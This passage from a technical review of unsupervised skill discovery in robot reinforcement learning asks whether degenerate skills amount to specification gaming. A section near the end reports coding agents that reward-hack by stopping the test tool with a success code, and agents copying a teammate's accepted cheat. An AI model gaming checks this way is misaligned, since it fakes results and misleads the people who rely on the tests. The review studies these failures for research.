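r = w(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The weight depends on how far φ(s) lies from the nearest labelled state of each kind. If those distances are d₀ for bad, d₁ for neutral and d₂ for good, then

w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

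A state that coincides with a good example and lies 3 units from the nearest neutral and bad ones has a weight of 1.86, while a state that coincides with a bad example and lies 3 units from the nearest good and neutral ones has a weight of 0.14. The same step therefore earns almost 14 times as much reward in the good region as in the bad one. METRA's map already places states close together if the robot can move quickly between them, so a few labels can cover many states without further training.

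In one test, the Ant robot was supposed to explore only to the north. Luan and colleagues added one point for each permitted square of floor it entered and subtracted one for each forbidden square. COLLIE scored 1,333, close to the 1,381 that the same method achieved with hand-written weights. METRA scored −1,426 because it explored without regard to the boundary. DIAYN scored −4, so its robot had barely left the starting point. With only 10 labels, COLLIE's average fell to 801 and its scores varied widely between runs.

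These labels also came from a program that applied the designer's rules. In COLLIE, METRA's distance reward prevents static skills, and the labels only influence where the robot goes.

### Adding a task reward

If the designer already has a task in mind, the task reward itself can serve as the guide. Gu and colleagues added Ant's usual reward for running forwards to DIAYN, and the robot learned several distinguishable gaits. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* introduces SDAX, which learns how much weight to give diversity. The policy maximises

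r_task + λ r_div,

while training adjusts λ to increase the task reward alone. To do this, the method compares the change to the policy that would improve the task score with the one that would improve diversity, and raises λ when they point in similar directions.

The researchers trained a simulated Unitree A1, the four-legged robot that Cui and colleagues also used, to leap over a 48-centimetre gap, climb onto a 25-centimetre platform and crawl under a 29-centimetre opening. With METRA's reward as r_div, the robot learned all three. It did less well with DIAYN's reward, which the paper attributes to a discriminator being able to tell skills apart by small differences. On the leaping task, the learned weight λ started at 10 and gradually fell, and it gave better results than four fixed weights between 0.01 and 10.

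SDAX uses diverse skills to find a solution, but that diversity is largely lost as training continues. On the leaping task, the agent cleared the gap with 43 per cent of randomly chosen codes early in training and 97 per cent by the end, because the skills had converged on similar behaviour. The paper calls this a "positive collapse". It is welcome if the designer needs one good leap, but a failure if the aim is a varied set of skills for later tasks.

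The designer still has to choose features. SDAX rewarded differences in body height for climbing and crawling, and in forward velocity for leaping. For a harder manoeuvre, kicking off a wall, the researchers first rewarded the robot only for following a path through the air, and it crashed its back into the wall. It succeeded once they also rewarded differences in roll, pitch and yaw. They list having to choose features by hand as a limitation.

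### What real robots needed

Cui's group and the SDAX researchers both transferred their policies to a real A1 robot. The SDAX robot leapt a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under a 27-centimetre obstacle. Both groups added reward terms unrelated to diversity, though neither lists a separate penalty for falling.

SDAX adds a bonus of 2 to the reward for every step the robot stays alive, and penalises high torque and commands beyond the limits of the joints and motors. Cui and colleagues use no such bonus. They penalise effort and unsteady movement, and subtract 1 for each collision. The collision penalty may discourage some falls, because a fallen robot touches the ground with more than its feet. Atanassov and colleagues used similar penalties for their ANYmal.

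Some of these terms make standing still more attractive. In SDAX, the reward falls by the difference between the robot's forward speed and a target speed. If the target were 1 metre per second, a motionless robot would still earn about 1 per step from the survival bonus, compared with about 2 for a robot moving at the target speed. Cui and colleagues have the policy output adjustments to a fixed reference pose, so a policy that outputs only zeros commands the robot to hold that pose.

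Both groups also randomised quantities such as friction and mass in simulation, so the policies would tolerate errors in the simulator. In SDAX, too much sensor noise during skill discovery made training unstable, because it hid the differences that the diversity reward depends on. The researchers therefore kept noise low during skill discovery and added more in a final stage of training.

### Is this reward design again?

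Unsupervised skill discovery was meant to spare people the work of writing rewards, including for tasks they cannot foresee. Feature lists, prompts, labels and penalties all bring back some of that work, along with its main risk, that the designer leaves out something that later turns out to matter.

The usual reply is that a little guidance serves many skills. Feature selection is good evidence for this. Gu and colleagues told the agent to attend to two velocity values and got a robot that runs in several directions, whereas ordinary reward design would need a reward for each direction. Because the choice of velocity did not depend on a particular destination, the skills could serve many navigation tasks.

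The reply is weaker when the guidance already contains a description of the test task. The prompt for the robot arm named the object and the order of events, and Hussonnois and colleagues derived their simulated labels from the rewards of the later tasks. SDAX needed different features for different obstacles. In these cases the designer has written much of a task reward in another form, even if that form is easier to write.

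Guidance is most valuable when the designer knows the general kind of task but not the specific one. A direct test would be to give one person an hour to write guidance and another an hour to write task rewards, then compare the resulting skills on tasks neither person had seen.

### Poses that satisfy the guide

Guidance doesn't always stop an agent from standing still. With a position prior, a robot can make its skills distinguishable by shifting its torso without moving its feet. Suppose its position wobbles with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the discriminator can reliably distinguish positions that are at least 6 centimetres apart. One upright stance and six leans around it then provide seven recognisable positions within a circle of radius 6 centimetres. Fifty codes would require a circle of radius about 22 centimetres, so the robot would probably have to step. A position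 prior therefore offers only weak protection against standing still when there are few codes.

Using velocity avoids this problem. A robot that stands still has zero velocity whatever its posture, so standing still can distinguish at most one code. Rocking back and forth does not help the robot much either, because its velocity keeps changing sign.

Cui and colleagues use three discriminators, which reduce the reward for posing but do not eliminate it. With 100 codes, the maximum reward is 4.61 per step. If a motionless robot holds a different posture and tilt for each code, the joint and gravity discriminators can identify the code with certainty, while the velocity discriminator can do no better than chance. The reward is then 3.07, two thirds of the maximum. Moving distinctively brings a higher reward, but an agent that has difficulty moving could still learn only to pose.

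Under the reward based on recorded motions, a humanoid frozen in one frame of a walk could earn as much per step as one that walks, because pretraining aims to give every frame of a recording the same direction. Rho and colleagues also end an imitation episode when the body strays too far from the recording, which would end a frozen humanoid's episode as the recorded walker moves on. This termination rule may therefore matter as much as the reward in keeping the humanoid moving. The rule cannot apply in the same way when the agent is looking for new behaviour, but the same policy handles both tasks, so the movement it learns from imitation may carry over.

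COLLIE gives no reward for holding a pose, but its weights create a small incentive to rock back and forth. If each step covers one unit of the map along the direction of the code, a step forwards from a state with weight 1.5 and then a step back from one with weight 1.2 earn a net reward of 0.3. Under METRA's unweighted reward, the two steps would cancel out. Continuing forwards from the second state would earn 2.7 over two steps, so rocking is worthwhile only where the robot cannot easily travel further.

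These loopholes follow from the reward formulas, but the papers do not report agents exploiting them. In their goal-reaching test, Rho and colleagues did observe a humanoid that often stood still instead of walking to the goal. It used skills from ASE, a rival method that learns from recorded motions. They explain that the humanoid's reward remained positive even when it did not move as intended.

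## Is this specification gaming?

A robot that earns full reward by standing still has met its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The label fits static skills and some early falls, but not every degenerate skill, and it is harder to apply to a method that has no task.

### Two definitions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a mistake in the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They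 use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. For a skill-discovery agent, that would include the termination rule and the choice of what the discriminator observes.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of the closely related term. It compares two reward functions: the proxy that the agent trains on and the true reward that the designer cares about. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

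J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

This means that an agent switching from π to π′ gets a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between policies can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

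Static skills can meet this condition if the true reward is distance travelled. Suppose one agent has 50 poses that never overlap, and another has 50 gaits, each sharing a tenth of its states with one other gait. The poses earn 3.91 per step and the gaits 3.84, so the discriminability reward is higher for the agent that stands still. If the gaits didn't overlap, the two agents would earn the same, and this pair would not meet the condition.

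But the condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. So a distance reward is also hackable if, for example, the designer wants a robot hand to turn a screw. The proof is for fixed reward functions, so it covers DIAYN only if the discriminator has stopped learning.

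Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some reference policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward, so that it is reasonable to optimise. Random behaviour is a natural reference for skill discovery. Park and colleagues found that DIAYN changed the state of Ant and HalfCheetah less than random behaviour. This meets the main condition if distance is the true reward and the trained skills were close to optimal, but their experiment did not measure the correlation.

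### Applying a test to each outcome

Both definitions suggest testing whether the agent earns a high training reward while failing the designer's purpose. "High" is relative to what the agent could have earned by behaving differently, since even a negative total can be the best available.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds a similar comparison into a set of small test environments. Each one has a performance function that the agent cannot see. An environment poses a specification problem if this function differs from the reward, and a robustness problem if the two agree. Skill-discovery environments have no built-in performance function, so researchers have to supply one, such as distance travelled or the score on a later task.

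The table assumes 50 codes and a designer who wants skills that help a robot to travel.

| Outcome | Training reward | Why the purpose fails | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different pose for each code | Close to the maximum of 3.91 per step | The robot stays where it is | Yes |
| The same run under every code, with slightly different head angles | Close to the maximum | A controller has no real choice between skills | Yes |
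| A deliberate fall when further steps have negative reward | Higher than for staying upright | The episode is over before the robot travels | Yes |
| A fall because the robot cannot balance, although survival would earn more | Lower than for staying upright | The same | No |
| Exactly the same behaviour under every code | Zero | There is only one skill | No |

Collapse under a discriminability reward is an optimisation failure, because the agent misses reward it could have earned. This also applies to DIAYN with a learned p(z). Collapse would not count as an optimisation failure for LSD with uncentred one-hot codes, where an agent with only one behaviour can still earn a substantial reward.

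Further training can help distinguish specification gaming from an optimisation failure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Better optimisation should make the unintended behaviour less common if the optimisation is at fault, but leave it in place or make it worse if the specification is. DIAYN's hurdle scores fell with further training, which suggests that the specification is at fault.

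Static poses are not a pure case of specification gaming, though, because equally distinct gaits would earn the same reward. A stronger learning algorithm might find the gaits more often, but the reward would not favour them.

### Three games and their loopholes

The best-known examples of specification gaming come from games, and their original sources describe rather different failures.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games using search rather than reinforcement learning. One program analyses a short recording of a person playing and finds locations in the console's memory whose values tend to rise, such as those that store the score or the level number. A second program then tries possible button presses and keeps those that make the values rise further.

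This software completed no lines in Tetris, and Murphy judged its placement of pieces worse than random. This may be because the game gives a few points for each piece placed, which rewards stacking pieces quickly instead of fitting them together. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the software paused and never resumed. Its objective had no term for finishing or continuing a game. It could pause because it reused button presses from the recording, where Murphy had pressed pause to get through the menus.

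Pausing does not always game the objective. In Bubble Bobble, the same software paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that pausing still looked like modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, kept rising. A robot holding a pose also keeps collecting reward without doing anything more, but it has no bad outcome to avoid.

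In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the player scores points by hitting targets along the route and gets no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Krakovna and colleagues call the reward for the targets a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning. OpenAI instead describes the points as the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect how well the agent raced.

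The boat is a clearer case of gaming than a static robot because it could score more by circling than by completing the course normally. An agent that maximised the score therefore had to abandon the race. A robot with a set of distinct poses usually earns little or no more reward than one with equally distinct gaits.

The third case comes from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents learn to die at a precise moment in Level 1, which makes them repeat part of that level. This earns more points than moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

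Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, list Road Runner among eight Atari games in which simple exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner this way. Saunders and colleagues, however, call it a local optimum that would never trap a human player. If an agent could score more by mastering Level 2, then dying on purpose is partly an optimisation failure as well as specification gaming. The same reasoning applies to a robot that settles for a recognisable dive.

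The Road Runner example is weaker evidence that a robot will fall on purpose to avoid negative rewards. The Road Runner agent may let the bird die because it then gets another chance to collect points, whereas a robot may fall because that ends the episode and stops the negative rewards.

### The noisy television

Curiosity rewards can fail in the opposite way to discriminability rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describe a reward that is high when the agent's own model predicts the next observation badly:

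r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action).

The reward should fall as the agent learns about a place, which encourages it to explore elsewhere. But some things remain unpredictable however much the agent learns. Suppose a television switches to one of 30 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model can assign the next channel a probability of only 1/30, so each press gives a reward of log 30, or 3.40, however many times the agent presses the button. The agent can therefore get a high reward by staying in front of the television, although the designer wanted it to explore.

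Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a reward for reaching the farthest one. They used squared prediction error as the curiosity reward, which creates the same incentive as the logarithm. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the maze had a television and the agents could change its channel, they learned much more slowly, but some still reached the goal consistently after enough training.

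*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. The first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. A later remedy was to measure the error only on features the agent can affect, but this fails if the agent has a remote control for the television.

Unlike the curiosity reward, which is vulnerable to things that nobody can predict, DIAYN's discriminability reward is vulnerable to things that are easy to control. DIAYN's agent would have no reason to watch the random television, because a random channel gives the discriminator no information about the code. But if the agent could choose the channel, it could assign a different one to each code and earn the maximum reward without leaving the room. A curious agent would soon stop earning reward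 from that television, because it could predict the result of every button press.

### Coding agents that end their own tests

Language-model agents now provide some of the clearest examples of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on programming problems, rewarding them when a standard testing tool reported that their code had passed. A model can get a pass without solving the problem by stopping the tool with a success code before it records any failed tests. Hu and colleagues took this trick and two others from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which already showed that reinforcement learning can bring out such behaviour.

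Hu and colleagues also ran the submitted code through a stricter evaluator that blocked all three tricks, which they used only for auditing and not for reward. When the instructions described the tricks, the standard pass rate rose during training for all four models, but the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it. The researchers confirmed a case of reward hacking only if the code contained a known trick, passed the standard evaluator and failed the strict one. This is the same test of high reward and failed purpose, with an added check for a known trick.

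A coding agent that stops a test early resembles a robot that falls over to end an episode, since both prevent a bad result from counting. The coding agent gains more because stopping the test turns a failure into a full pass, while falling only stops the robot from losing more reward.

The behaviour can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke the rule, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

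The comparison between coding agents and skill-discovery agents has limits. Coding agents have a stated task, and in Vaid's experiments they also had a rule against cheating. A strict evaluator can determine whether their code works. A skill-discovery agent is given no task or instructions, and there are no correct answers to check its skills against.

Reward hacking and static skills may also change differently as agents become more capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. A coding agent needs some knowledge of a testing tool to defeat it, but a robot needs very little ability to hold a pose, so static skills are a problem even for weak agents.

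### Can an agent game a specification without a task?

One objection to calling this specification gaming is that skill discovery has no intended outcome to miss. DIAYN's objective is to make skills distinguishable, and fifty different poses achieve that. Some of those poses may prove useful, as holding still did in inverted pendulum, and a varied set of skills may rightly include standing, crouching and lying down. On this view, criticising the robot for not running judges it by a goal that was not part of the reward.

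A related objection is that DIAYN's objective is incomplete rather than wrong. In CoastRunners, circling scored higher than finishing the race. In DIAYN, distinct poses can earn the same reward as distinct gaits, so the designer has left the choice between them to the learning process. On this view, the agent has picked one of many acceptable solutions rather than exploited a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues say that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the desirable from the undesirable.

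But Eysenbach and colleagues did have a purpose, which was to learn skills that would make later tasks easier. They used discriminability as a stand-in for usefulness because they could measure it without knowing those tasks. Their randomness term is strong evidence that they did not consider barely different skills acceptable.

The noisy television example also shows that a reward can have a purpose without specifying a task. The curiosity reward is meant to make an agent explore, and researchers treat watching random channels as a failure even if the maze contains no goal. Usefulness for later tasks is a vaguer purpose than exploration, but researchers can still test for it.

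Experiments that change only the specification also support calling this behaviour specification gaming. Ant learned to run when Gu and colleagues limited DIAYN's discriminator to Ant's velocity, so its earlier poses were not simply a failure of the learning algorithm. The designer had corrected the specification, in Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense of the word.

The case for calling this specification gaming is stronger if the label applies to the whole set of skills rather than to a single pose. Three of the 16 skills LSD's Ant learned are poses, and they may well be useful additions. But when every skill is a pose, a controller choosing among them can only change the robot's posture and cannot make it walk.
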